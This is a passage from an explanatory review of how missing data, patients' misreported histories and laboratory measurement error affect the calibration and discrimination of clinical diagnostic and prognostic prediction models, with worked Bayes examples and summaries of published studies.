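The disagreement with Catoire and colleagues is largely about which probability to estimate. Mertens defines a patient's true risk as the risk given all the predictors, including the missing ones. By this definition, a silent accident victim has a risk of 18% or 9.0%, depending on what she takes, and an estimate of 40% is wrong. But 40 of every 100 silent patients have a brain injury, and a doctor deciding whom to scan first would want to know that. In Mertens's simulations, the test patients had missing values for the same reasons as the training patients, so the indicators'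 better scores reflected better predictions in that setting.

His warning matters more for prognosis, or predicting a future event. A future death can't cause a gap in today's record. If gaps in old records depend on who later died, someone may have filled in or edited the records afterwards, and a new patient's record won't contain that clue.

### Using the same method throughout

The developers of QRISK3, a British model that predicts heart disease and stroke, filled in missing values using multiple imputation that included the outcome. In use, the model instead replaces a missing value with the average for the patient's age and sex. Tsvetanova and colleagues tested how such mismatches affect a model.

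The researchers simulated people with two predictors, one always present and the other missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of them. One person in five had the outcome. Each simulation used 100,000 people to build the models and another 100,000 to test them, and the researchers ran 600 combinations of conditions 100 times each. They compared complete-case analysis, mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern sub-models. Earlier simulations, including those of Sisk and colleagues, kept the reasons for missing values the same at every stage, but the new ones also let those reasons change between building and testing.

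Some models give no result until the doctor has entered every predictor. Developers of such models should build and test them on complete data or use multiple imputation that includes the outcome. The main exception was when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, because every method of handling missing values in the test data then gave biased estimates of the model's performance.

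If doctors may leave values missing, it is safe to fill the gaps with the same method when building, testing and using the model. Mismatches mostly harmed calibration, and even closely related methods were not interchangeable. When a clinic planned to use regression imputation, testing with multiple imputation gave the wrong calibration if the imputation omitted the outcome, but only a small error if it included the outcome. The test result depended much more on how the testers filled the gaps than on how the developers had. Researchers who test someone else's model should therefore fill gaps the way the clinic will, even if the developers used a different method.

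A mismatch can cause large errors when gaps are informative. If developers build and test the accident model on complete cases, and the hospital then enters "no" for anyone who can't answer, the model will appear perfectly calibrated in the test. In use, it will predict about 6 brain injuries among the 150 patients who can't answer, although 60 of them have one.

Tsvetanova and colleagues repeated the comparison on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 3.1% of whom died within 90 days. A measure of lung function was missing for 18%. If the clinic planned to fill in missing values by regression, testing the model with multiple imputation gave similar results, and vice versa. Testing with averages, complete cases or sub-models gave quite different results. The study concerns prognosis, not diagnosis. The registry data also already excluded any variable with more than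 20% of its values missing, which may have made the methods look more alike.

Developers can also pick the wrong type of model if they test the candidates on data with unrealistic gaps. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose among three classifiers on 64 public datasets, using either scattered gaps or one continuous gap. Choosing with the wrong kind of gap lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 1.14 percentage points, and by 2.46 points when 30% of the data were missing. They did not set out to study medical records, but those can have both kinds of gap, since a disconnected monitor leaves a continuous gap and occasional skipped readings leave scattered ones.

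When a clinic will allow missing values, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend regression imputation or pattern sub-models, because developers can publish them without sharing patients' data. However, their simulations favored sub-models: with 100,000 people and only one incomplete predictor, no pattern of missing values was rare.

### Comparisons on hospital records

Most comparisons on real records concern prognosis. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, used 30,862 episodes of patients with a catheter in a large vein to predict bloodstream infections over the next seven days. Missing indicators, which are variables that mark whether a value is missing, did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.782. Filling in medians or the most common category reached 0.776, and regression imputation reached 0.768. Models with indicators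 were also generally better calibrated, and their data took the least time to prepare. Including the outcome in multiple imputation made no clear difference, although it matters a good deal in simulations.

The best and worst of these three AUROCs differ by only 0.014, so a hospital would lose little discrimination by choosing a method that is easier to run or less sensitive to changes in how data are recorded.

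Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, studied 886 children on ventilators in a Californian intensive care unit. They filled the gaps in the real records to make a complete dataset, then deleted values in 300 ways, varying how much data was missing and why. The models predicted the child's blood pressure 4 hours later and whether doctors would be able to remove the breathing tube 12 hours later.

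Carrying the last value forward estimated the deleted values most accurately, followed by a random forest. Carrying values forward also generally led to the best predictions, with an average advantage of 1.28% (range 0 to 7.2%). Performance depended more on how many values were missing than on why they were missing. The children in the study had nursing assessments at least every four hours, so the last value was usually recent. A general practitioner seeing a patient for the first time in two years has no recent value to carry forward.

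The Bordeaux trauma data are closer to diagnosis, because the patients already had their injuries when they arrived. Adding indicators for missing values to multiple imputation worsened the Brier score there from 0.228 to 0.299. Catoire and colleagues suggest that their regression lacked the terms that would let an indicator's weight vary between patients. Giving every patient a 50% risk would have scored better, at 0.25, so the lack of these terms may not fully explain the result, which is poor evidence against indicators in general.

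Sub-models had the best overall score in Bordeaux but did badly on rare patterns of missing values. For the 15 patients with neither an oxygen reading nor a clotting history, they scored 0.343, compared with 0.236 for multiple imputation (lower is better).

Information about which values are missing may improve diagnostic predictions more than these prognostic studies suggest, because a disease that is already present can directly cause a value to be missing, as when a brain injury leaves someone unable to speak. For the same reason, diagnostic models may also lose more accuracy than prognostic models if the reasons for missing values change.

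### Missingness shift

Suppose that the accident hospital connects its records to a pharmacy database. Staff no longer need to ask patients about their medicines, but technical faults leave the list missing for 10% of patients, with or without a brain injury. The true risk of brain injury among patients without a list is now 10%, but a model that uses missing indicators or pattern sub-models still predicts 40%.

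The model is also wrong about patients who have a list, because having one no longer suggests that a patient was well enough to talk. The risk for patients known to take anticoagulants is now 18%, but the model predicts 9.0%. For those known not to take them, the risk is 9.0% and the model predicts 4.2%. Among the 900 patients with a list, the model predicts about 43 brain injuries when there are 90. Multiple imputation is now right for all three groups, although it was wrong for all of them under the old arrangement.

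A hospital could easily overlook the change because the proportion of patients with no information about anticoagulants has only fallen from 15% to 10%, which looks like an improvement. To find the fault, the hospital would have to compare predictions with final diagnoses separately for patients with and without a list.

Smaller changes in practice have the same effect. Catoire and colleagues give the example of oxygen readings becoming routine for every patient. Researchers can also create a shift if, during a study, they collect extra data that the clinic won't collect afterwards.

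Using a model may change what doctors record. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* contrasts two ways of using the same model. If software calculates the risk in the background and flags only high-risk patients, doctors may not know which predictors it uses and will probably keep recording as before. If doctors fill in a printed score chart that includes cholesterol, they are likely to start measuring it in patients they would not have tested before, so a missing cholesterol value will mean something different.

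A model can ignore the gaps and estimate the values-only probability. This works in the pharmacy example because the diagnosis fully explained the original gaps, so multiple imputation could recover the true pattern of anticoagulant use. It can fail when doctors order tests for reasons they never record, as in Delord's lactate study, because the model's estimates still depend on which patients the doctors tested.

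*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ignoring recording patterns helps a model transfer to patients whose data are recorded differently. The study used data from 31,692 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, where the number of tests differs between weekend and weekday admissions. Using the first day's laboratory results, the researchers trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients. Both sets then predicted the survival of the same weekend patients, so any difference in performance came from training on weekday patients instead of weekend ones.

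The measure was the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but takes into account when patients die. A network that used only the sequence of test results had a C-index 0.016 lower when moved. The drop was 0.011 both for a network that also used missing-value indicators and the time since the previous measurement, and for Jeanselme and colleagues' own network. Besides survival, their network has to predict which tests doctors will order next and when, which is meant to teach it how recording works. At 30 days, its C-index dropped by 0.013, compared with 0.021 for the network with indicators.

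These differences are smaller than the margin of error, so the study doesn't show that any method is safer than the others, though it gives some reason to doubt that ignoring gaps is automatically safe. The study also concerns a mild shift within one hospital, and it compares how well the models rank patients, whereas much of the harm in the pharmacy example is to calibration.

In 2026, Hong and colleagues tested a network that condenses each pattern of gaps into a short list of numbers, so that it treats similar patterns similarly and can handle patterns absent from the training data. They measured its error in simulations, where each person's true risk was known. When the reasons for gaps differed between training and testing, the error rose from 0.158 to 0.171 with missing indicators and from 0.158 to 0.163 with the new network. The error of regression imputation, which does not use the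 pattern of gaps, barely changed, from 0.167 to 0.166. After the shift, missing indicators no longer outperformed regression imputation, and the new network did so only slightly.

The benefit was less clear in British general practice records, where Hong and colleagues trained models on patients in London and tested them in North East England. In predicting kidney disease, the new network's risk estimates fitted the outcomes better than those of the other methods, but it ranked patients no better. For heart disease and stroke in people with diabetes, the methods performed almost equally well. For deaths from any cause, the method using ordinary missing indicators ranked patients slightly better than the new network, with a C-index of 0.706 against 0.700.

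## Symptoms and histories that patients forget, misreport or withhold

A wrong answer in a patient's record is harder to detect than a blank because it looks the same as a right one. Imputation and missing-value indicators can't help, since no value is missing. The harm depends on how often patients give wrong answers, and on whether sick patients do so more often than healthy ones.

### How an account goes wrong

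To answer a doctor's question, a patient has to understand it, remember the relevant facts, use them to judge the answer, and state it. Psychologists call these steps comprehension, recall, evaluation and expression, and the answer can go wrong at any of them.

Vague or incomplete accounts of symptoms may help to explain why people with acromegaly, a hormone disorder that can permanently disfigure them, typically wait about five years for a diagnosis. For example, a middle-aged man might see his doctor about fatigue and say that it started recently, which to him may mean a year or two ago. He can't remember any other changes and wonders whether he is just getting older. He has come only because his son insisted. He is preoccupied with the son, who is out of work, and volunteers nothing more. The doctor examines him, finds nothing and asks him to come back in a month.

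The wording of a question can change the answer. In one experiment, students watched a film of a car crash that showed no broken glass. Of those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, 32% later said they had seen broken glass, compared with 14% of those asked about cars that "hit" each other. Doctors' questions can also be ambiguous. "Do you feel better?" may mean "Have you improved?" or "Are you back to normal?"

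Patients can misjudge their health when the standard they compare themselves with shifts. Someone who has adapted to a chronic illness may feel fine without any objective improvement. What patients report also depends on their surroundings and on who is asking. Volunteers rated their own health at 9.4 on an 11-point scale in a pleasant office, but at 8.1 in a hot, noisy laboratory that smelled bad. People also distort their answers more in face-to-face interviews than on paper, and more with an authority such as a doctor than with a peer.

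These experiments are good evidence that answers can go wrong in these ways. But many used students and few involved illness, so they are a poor guide to how often patients' answers go wrong.

### What patients forget

In a more direct test, 104 people kept health diaries for three months, noting their symptoms, illnesses, injuries, medicines and visits to health professionals. Researchers then tested their memory, either immediately or one or three months later. Without help, the participants recalled 47% of the events they had written down. A checklist helped them recall 29% of the events they had forgotten, which would raise the total to about 62%. A cognitive interview, a structured technique for prompting memory, helped them recall only 6% of the forgotten events.

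A doctor who asks about a specific symptom should do better than 47%, since the diaries included many minor events and the participants had to remember them unprompted. Major events are easier to check. In *Recall Strategies and Memory for Health Care Visits*, Jobe, White and colleagues compared people's accounts of their medical appointments with providers' records and found that people reported 20% too few visits. Asking them to recall the visits in forward or reverse chronological order did not help, but they did slightly better when they could name the visits in any order.

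According to *Patient recall and recall bias of health state and health status* (2004), people are better at remembering which symptoms they had than how intense their pain was. A patient's report of whether they had chest pain last month is therefore a more reliable input to a diagnostic model than their score for how intense it was.

People also misremember events. They can merge several similar episodes into one typical episode, and they tend to date events too recently, an error known as telescoping. When researchers asked residents of Seattle whether anyone had tried to rob them in the last six months, 9.2% said yes. Only 1.5% said yes when the question asked about the time since the eruption of Mount St Helens, which was also six months earlier. Telescoping can make a long-standing symptom look sudden, which matters for any model that uses the time of onset. People can even remember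 events that never took place. In another experiment, participants read short accounts of events from their own childhood, one of which the researchers had made up, and claimed to remember 29% of the false events and 68% of the real ones.

Prompting does not always improve recall, although the checklist in the diary study worked. Students who had memorised 30 words were less likely to recall a particular word when they saw the other 29 (20% succeeded) than when they had to recall the whole list (55%). A long list of symptoms might similarly make it harder for patients to recall the one that matters.

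### What patients withhold

Patients also withhold things that they remember. For *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked two groups of American adults in online surveys whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the younger group, whose average age was 36, 81% of 2,011 people had done so, compared with 61% of 2,499 people in the older group, who were all 50 or over.

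Patients most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice (46% of the younger group and 31% of the older), and next most often that they had not understood the instructions (32% and 24%). About a fifth to a quarter of each group had hidden an unhealthy diet. Some other omissions could mislead a diagnostic model more directly. In the younger group, 23% had hidden that they were not taking a medicine as prescribed, and 15% had deliberately not mentioned a medicine they were taking.

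For each item they withheld, people chose their reasons from a list. The younger group said they didn't want to be judged or lectured in 82% of the cases where that reason was an option, and that they were embarrassed in 61%. In 45% of cases they didn't want to take up the clinician's time, and in 39% they didn't think the information mattered. The older group gave the same main reasons somewhat less often. A doctor can do something about embarrassment, but a patient who thinks a fact is irrelevant has no reason to mention it unless asked.

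Someone who hid one thing from one doctor twenty years ago counts towards the 81%, so the figure can't be used to estimate the chance that a given answer is false. None of the survey's seven items was a symptom. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey published in 2026, 82.5% of 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit answered "no" when asked whether they had told a doctor about it. That survey didn't establish that all of them went to the appointment, so it doesn't show that four in five patients conceal their use of AI.

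### What a "yes" or a "no" is worth

No study described here measured how often patients misreport a particular symptom to a doctor, so the reporting rates below are illustrative. In the Bayes example, 260 of 1,000 patients have the symptom. Suppose that 70% of them report it, and that 5% of the 740 patients without the symptom also report it. Then 219 patients say they have the symptom, 182 correctly and 37 incorrectly. Of those 219, 57 (26%) have the disease, compared with 43 (5.5%) of the 781 who say they don't have the symptom. With perfect reporting, the figures would be 31% and 2.7%.

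For the general formula, let *a* be the proportion of people with the disease who have the symptom, and *b* the proportion of people without the disease who have it. Let *r* be the chance that someone with the symptom reports it, and *f* the chance that someone without it does. A "yes" can come from either kind of person, so its probability among people with the disease is *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*). Dividing by the same expression for people without the disease gives the likelihood ratio:

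LR("yes") = [*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)] / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

LR("no") = [(1 − *r*)*a* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)] / [(1 − *r*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)]

With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2, *r* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.05, the first ratio is 0.57/0.18, or 3.2, and the second is 0.43/0.82, or 0.52. A reported symptom therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 3.2, and a denial divides them by 1.9. If the model knew for certain whether the symptom was present, its presence would multiply the odds by 4 and its absence would divide them by 4. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving count equally, a report has 83% of the effect of known presence, and a denial has 47% of the effect of known absence.

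Misreporting weakens a "no" answer more than a "yes" answer, even though a smaller share of "no" answers are false (10%, compared with 17%). The 78 patients who wrongly say "no" have a 31% risk of disease, compared with 2.7% for those who truthfully say "no", so they account for 24 of the 43 cases among patients who answer "no". A few high-risk patients can change the average risk of a low-risk group proportionally more than a few low-risk patients change that of a high-risk group.

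The contrast is sharper when patients conceal a symptom but never invent it. If half the people with the symptom hide it, a "yes" still raises the probability to 31%, but a "no" lowers it only to 6.9%. Over-reporting reverses the asymmetry. If 95% of people with the symptom report it, but so do 30% of those without it, a "yes" raises the probability to just 17%, while a "no" lowers it to 3.4%.

Some people over-reported their family history in a trial of an online questionnaire for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel and womb cancer. *Adaptation and early implementation of the PREdiction model for gene mutations (PREMM5™)* compares the risk scores of 124 people who entered their own family histories with scores that genetic counsellors calculated after interviewing them. The questionnaire wrongly classed 20 people (16%) as at risk, ten of whom had no relevant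 cancer history. It missed nobody whom the counsellors considered at risk, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest rate of misses.

### When the disease affects the answer

The formula assumes that people with and without the disease misreport at the same rates. In the example, this misreporting moves both answers closer to the 10% starting point. Random error in measurements such as blood pressure weakens a predictor in a similar way.

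The assumption is often wrong. In *Friday Reflection 27 The Poor Historian*, a physician points out that dementia, delirium and psychiatric disease can leave a patient unable to give an accurate history, and he treats a failed history as itself an examination finding. Shame can also make a history inaccurate. Someone whose liver disease comes from drinking has more reason to understate his drinking than someone whose liver is healthy. The table shows how the Bayes example changes when the rates differ. In every row except the first, 5% of the people without the symptom falsely report it.

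| People with the disease who report the symptom if they have it | People without the disease who report it if they have it | Probability of disease after "yes" | Probability of disease after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 26% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 37% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 90% | 7.9% | 10.6% |

When people with the disease are less willing to report the symptom than people without it, both answers become less informative. When they are more willing, a "yes" can be stronger evidence than the symptom itself, because willingness to mention the symptom is then also a sign of the disease. In the last row, people with the disease report the symptom so rarely that a "yes" lowers the probability of disease and a "no" raises it slightly.

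Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, derive the same result for models with a single continuous predictor. Random error lowers the AUROC. A systematic error that is the same for everybody, such as each patient understating their weight by two kilograms, leaves it unchanged. An error that differs between people with and without the disease can raise or lower the AUROC.

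A rise in the AUROC from this cause can be misleading. If researchers collect histories after the diagnosis, people who know they are ill may have searched their memories harder than healthy people. A model built on those histories might learn the 37% in the fourth row. But new patients don't yet know their diagnosis, and if they report as in the second row, the correct figure is 26%.

Sicker people may withhold more. In both of Levy and colleagues' groups, people who rated their own health as worse were more likely to have kept something from a clinician. In the older group, the odds were 20% lower with each step toward better health on a five-point scale. But sick people see doctors more often and so have more chances to withhold something at least once, so the survey doesn't establish that they are less candid at any one visit.

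### Models that learn from patients' answers

Developers don't need to know *r* or *f* if they train a model on what patients said. Counting the outcomes of people who answered "yes" and "no" gives 26% and 5.5% directly, even when the errors are related to the disease. Probabilities taken from textbooks or from carefully verified symptoms don't account for errors in patients' answers.

BRCAPRO, a model of the second type, uses Bayes' theorem and the laws of inheritance to estimate whether someone carries a harmful mutation in the genes BRCA1 or BRCA2, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It treats the reported family history as true. *Effect of Misreported Family History on Mendelian Mutation Prediction Models* (Katki, 2004) gives the example of a 50-year-old Ashkenazi Jewish woman without cancer whose mother had breast cancer at 70, and who doesn't know that her grandmother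 had ovarian cancer at 50. BRCAPRO gives her a 3.5% probability of carrying a mutation, but would give 19% if the grandmother's diagnosis were included. Counsellors often offer a genetic test when the probability is above 10%, so she might never get one. People report only 44% of ovarian cancers in second-degree relatives such as grandmothers and aunts.

Katki also worked out which mistakes most distort a woman's estimated odds of being a carrier. If she leaves out her own cancer, the estimate is too low by a factor equal to the hazard ratio, which is how many times more often carriers develop that cancer at that age than non-carriers. For BRCA1 and breast cancer, this factor falls from about 20 at young ages to 7 at old ages. Leaving out the cancer of a parent, sibling or child lowers the odds by a smaller factor, which falls from about 7.5 to 2.5. Getting the age at diagnosis wrong matters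 less. For a relative's cancer, an error of up to 15 years changes the odds by at most 70%, and one of up to 5 years by at most 20%.

Guan, Parmigiani and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Hereditary Cancers Using Neural Networks*, tested how much training on flawed family histories can make up for the errors in them. They simulated families according to BRCAPRO's own assumptions, then added errors to the histories at misreporting rates taken from earlier studies. With true histories, BRCAPRO predicted breast cancer over the next ten years with an AUROC of 0.668. With the flawed histories, its AUROC fell to 0.627 and it predicted about 23% more cancers than occurred. This is the opposite direction of error from Katki's example, probably because healthy relatives far outnumber sick ones, so even a low rate of false reports adds many cancers that never happened.

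Guan and colleagues then trained two neural networks and a logistic regression on 800,000 families with the same kinds of error. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.64 on new families, and their predicted totals were within 6% of the actual number of cancers. The regression did nearly as well as the networks, so most of the benefit came from training on reported histories rather than from using a more flexible model. Training corrected calibration much better than discrimination, since it cannot recover diagnoses that nobody reported. The networks had reached an AUROC of 0.66 with true histories.

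### When the way of asking changes

The repair works only while patients keep misreporting in the same way. Suppose the clinic in the Bayes example replaces its doctors' open questions with a checklist, and 90% of patients with the symptom now report it, but so do 15% of those without it. The correct probabilities of disease become 22% after a "yes" and 3.8% after a "no". A model trained on the old answers still gives 26% and 5.5%, so it predicts 126 cases among 1,000 patients when there are 100. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, nevertheless rises from 0.695 to 0.725, because the checklist answers are more informative.

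Such changes are realistic. *How experiences become data* describes two trials of malaria and HIV drugs in which participants reported more in response to a checklist than to a general question, and still more in in-depth interviews. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that differences in how people measure predictors can severely affect a model's performance, especially its calibration. Luijken and colleagues suggest that the model itself may cause such a change, because doctors who know which predictors it uses may measure them more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the disease. The errors would then differ between sick and healthy patients, even if they did not in the training data.

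Patients may also disclose less to a chatbot than to a doctor. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor typing messages and 3.85 with a chatbot. Developers have sometimes assumed the opposite, that people will disclose more to a machine because it can't judge them, and some earlier experiments supported this.

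The difference between the typing doctor and the chatbot could have been chance. Many participants assigned to the typing doctor also seem to have thought they were chatting with a machine, since their average rating on that question was 5.1 out of 7. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people prefer to disclose in person than that they distrust chatbots in particular. The participants also had no real secrets at stake. Still, a developer who trains a model on histories taken by doctors can't assume that patients will give a chatbot the same answers. If the chatbot runs on a language model, it may also accept a false answer without question.

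### Wrong histories that barely mattered

The strongest evidence that misreporting may do little harm comes from a Dutch study, *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* (van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2017). It covered 2,363 general practice patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The researchers calculated each patient's CHA2DS2-VASc score, which gives points for age, sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, previous stroke and disease of the blood vessels. They calculated it first from the diagnosis codes in the doctor's computer, and again after reading the patient's whole file, including test results and specialists' letters.

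The two versions often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.90 for diabetes but only 0.56 for heart failure. Yet the score predicted death about equally well from either source, with a c-statistic of 0.684 from the codes and 0.681 from the full files, and calibration hardly changed.

Van Doorn and colleagues suggest that the errors average out across several predictors, helped by the score's crude weights of one or two points. Another likely reason is that age and sex came from municipal registers and were the same in both versions. Age is a powerful predictor of death, and these patients ranged widely around a median of 77, so much of the score's ability to rank them did not depend on the error-prone codes. The full files were also an imperfect standard, because the researchers examined no patients and relied on much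 the same information as the doctors who had entered the codes. They may therefore have missed errors that appeared in both the files and the codes.

Errors that average out across a group can still affect an individual patient's treatment. The codes gave the correct total for 41% to 85% of patients, depending on the score. Treatment guidelines distinguish between scores of 0, 1 and 2 or more, so a single wrong point can change whether a doctor recommends a drug to prevent clots.

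The Dutch study's result is a poor guide to diagnosis from symptoms, because the errors were in doctors' coding rather than in what patients remembered or disclosed, and the outcome was death during the next few years rather than a disease already present that might distort the patient's answers. A model that relies mainly on what patients say also has fewer reliable predictors to compensate for errors. In the Bayes example, which uses only one symptom, misreporting at the original rates lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.695. BRCAPRO, which depends almost entirely on reported family history, lost 0.04 in Guan and colleagues' simulation, compared with no loss in the Dutch study.

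## Imprecise laboratory results and bedside measurements

Laboratory results and bedside measurements are inexact, although they don't depend on what a patient remembers or is willing to say. If a nurse takes blood from a healthy man on two consecutive mornings, the two cholesterol results will probably differ, even though his health hasn't changed. A diagnostic model usually receives only one of these results.

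### Variation in the person and in the assay

The two results differ mainly because of biological and analytical variation. Biological variation is the natural fluctuation of a substance around a person's own set point over a day, a month or a season. Analytical variation is the imprecision of the assay, the laboratory's method of measuring the substance. Gounden and Moodley (2025) explain in *What's in a number* that the same sample run twice in quick succession on the same machine can give different results.

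Laboratories express both biological and analytical variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If the biological variation (CV_I) is 5% and the analytical variation (CV_A) is 3%, the total is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8%. A single result falls within about 11% of the person's set point 95% of the time.

When a doctor compares two results, both of them vary, so the difference between them varies by √2 times as much. The reference change value (RCV) is the difference that two results from an unchanged patient would exceed only 5% of the time:

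RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

With 5% and 3%, this comes to about 16%. A rise in cholesterol from 5.0 to 5.6 could easily be due to chance, but a rise to 6.0 would be unusual if the person's true level had not changed.

Tests differ widely, as these figures from *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* show.

| Blood test | Biological variation | Analytical variation | Reference change value |
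|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Potassium | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Cholesterol | 6.0% | 2.0% | 17% |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 6.0% | 4.6% | 21% |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 19% | 5.6% | 56% |
| Total bilirubin | 22% | 2.2% | 61% |

Almost all the variation in bilirubin comes from the patient, so a better analyser would hardly reduce it. The figures also depend on the laboratory. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses 4.7% and 2.5% for creatinine, which would give a reference change value of 15% instead of 21%. The formula for this value assumes that everyone has the same biological variation, as *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* points out.

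### Three types of measurement error

In their 2019 paper, Luijken and colleagues relate an everyday measurement W to a more exact measurement X of the same thing:

W = ψ + θX + ε

Here ψ is a shift that is the same for everyone, θ is a multiplier, and ε is a random deviation that averages zero. Random error means that ψ = 0 and θ = 1, so only ε affects the measurement. Ordinary biological and analytical variation is of this type.

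Error is systematic when ψ is not 0 or θ is not 1. For example, a new brand of glucose meter might read half a unit higher for every patient, or heavier people might understate their weight by more than lighter people.

Measurement error is differential when ψ, θ or the size of ε differs between people with and without the disease. This can happen when doctors measure more carefully because they suspect the disease.

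### How random error weakens a predictor

Suppose a blood marker averages one unit higher in people with a disease than in people without it, and its true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Logistic regression then gives the marker a slope equal to the difference between the two averages divided by the variance, here 1/1² = 1. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of disease by *e*, or about 2.7.

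Now add random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages stay one unit apart, because the errors cancel out, but the variance within each group rises to 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The slope falls to 1/1.25 = 0.8, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by only 2.2. In general, random error shrinks the slope by this factor:

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the error varied as much as the marker itself, the slope would halve.

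The slope shrinks because extreme readings are partly due to measurement error. Within either group, people whose reading is two units above the group's mean have true values that average only 1.6 units above it. A high reading is therefore weaker evidence of disease than an equally high true value would be.

The estimate of 0.8 is right for a model that will use readings with the same amount of error, but wrong as a measure of how strongly the marker itself is related to the disease. Measurement error lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.74, because the readings of sick and healthy people overlap more, but the predicted probabilities still match the observed frequencies.

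### When the measurement changes

The model's probabilities stop matching actual disease rates if the amount of measurement error changes between building and use. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and developers build the model on exact research measurements. The model gives a probability of 58% for a reading three units above the healthy average, but in a clinic whose readings have the random error described above, only 45% of patients with that reading have the disease. It gives 2.4% for a reading one unit below the healthy average, where the correct figure is 3.2%, so its predictions are too extreme in both directions.

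A more precise measurement can also make a model's risk estimates less accurate. If developers build the model on the noisy readings and the clinic then switches to an exact assay, the AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.76, but the model predicts a 45% risk for patients whose actual risk is 58%.

Statisticians describe such faults with two numbers. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions have the right spread, below 1 when they are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close together. The slope is 0.8 in the first clinic and 1.25 in the second. The calibration intercept is 0 when the predictions are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low.

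A systematic shift mainly affects the intercept. If a new analyser reads half a unit too high for everyone, a model built on exact measurements overestimates every patient's odds by a factor of 1.65, but its AUROC does not change. A patient with a 10% risk appears to have a 15% risk.

In 2019, Luijken and colleagues simulated 432 combinations of measurement error, testing each one 10,000 times on 2,000 simulated patients. The calibration slope stayed at 1 when the error was the same in building and testing the model. When a one-predictor model was tested on data with more random error than the data used to build it, its average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and its typical calibration slope was 0.38. With less error in testing, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the slope was 3.1. When the multiplier θ also changed, the slopes ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 with more random error in testing and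 from 2.16 to 3.16 with less.

The random error in these conditions ranged from half to twice the true spread, which is more than one would expect from most routine blood tests. The damage was also smaller when the model had a second predictor that did not change.

Differential error also reduced performance. In one simulation, a model was trained on data in which measurements were more precise for sick people than for healthy people. When it was tested on data with equally precise measurements for everyone, its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and its calibration slope was 0.78.

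### Changed measurements in real diagnostic models

Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, repeated the exercise with real patients. Their models predicted ovarian cancer in 5,914 women with a mass near the ovary, the mutations behind Lynch syndrome in 19,866 people with bowel cancer and, in 75 women, whether an early pregnancy was developing in the womb. In each of nine examples, they built a model with one version of a predictor and tested it with another, then swapped the two. They built and tested each model on the same patients, so only the measurement differed.

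| Predictor when building → when testing | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of tumour's solid part: capped at 50 mm → not capped | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.009 |
| Blood flow in tumour: four grades → lowest or highest only | −0.12 | 0.85 | −0.008 |
| Bowel cancer in family: close and more distant relatives → close relatives only | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.007 |
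| Pregnancy hormone: blood → urine | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Pregnancy hormone: urine → blood | 1.43 | 1.67 | +0.08 |
| Pregnancy hormone in blood: one test kit → another | 0.05 | 1.01 | +0.01 |

The study's main ranges, from −0.70 to 1.43 for the intercept and from 0.50 to 1.67 for the slope, come entirely from the switch between blood and urine in the 75 pregnant women. These estimates are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the intercept of 1.43 is 0.31 to 2.54.

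The two larger datasets give smaller but much more certain figures, with intercepts between −0.44 and 0.41. An intercept of 0.41 means the true odds were about one and a half times the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of about 14%. Each of these changes moved the AUROC by less than 0.01. The worst fault with the ovarian model came from a forgotten rule rather than an instrument. The original model counted any solid part larger than 50 mm as 50 mm, and the researchers simulated a clinic that forgets to do this.

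Each example changed only one predictor, but a hospital that replaces its main analyser may change a dozen at once, and the errors could then add up or partly cancel.

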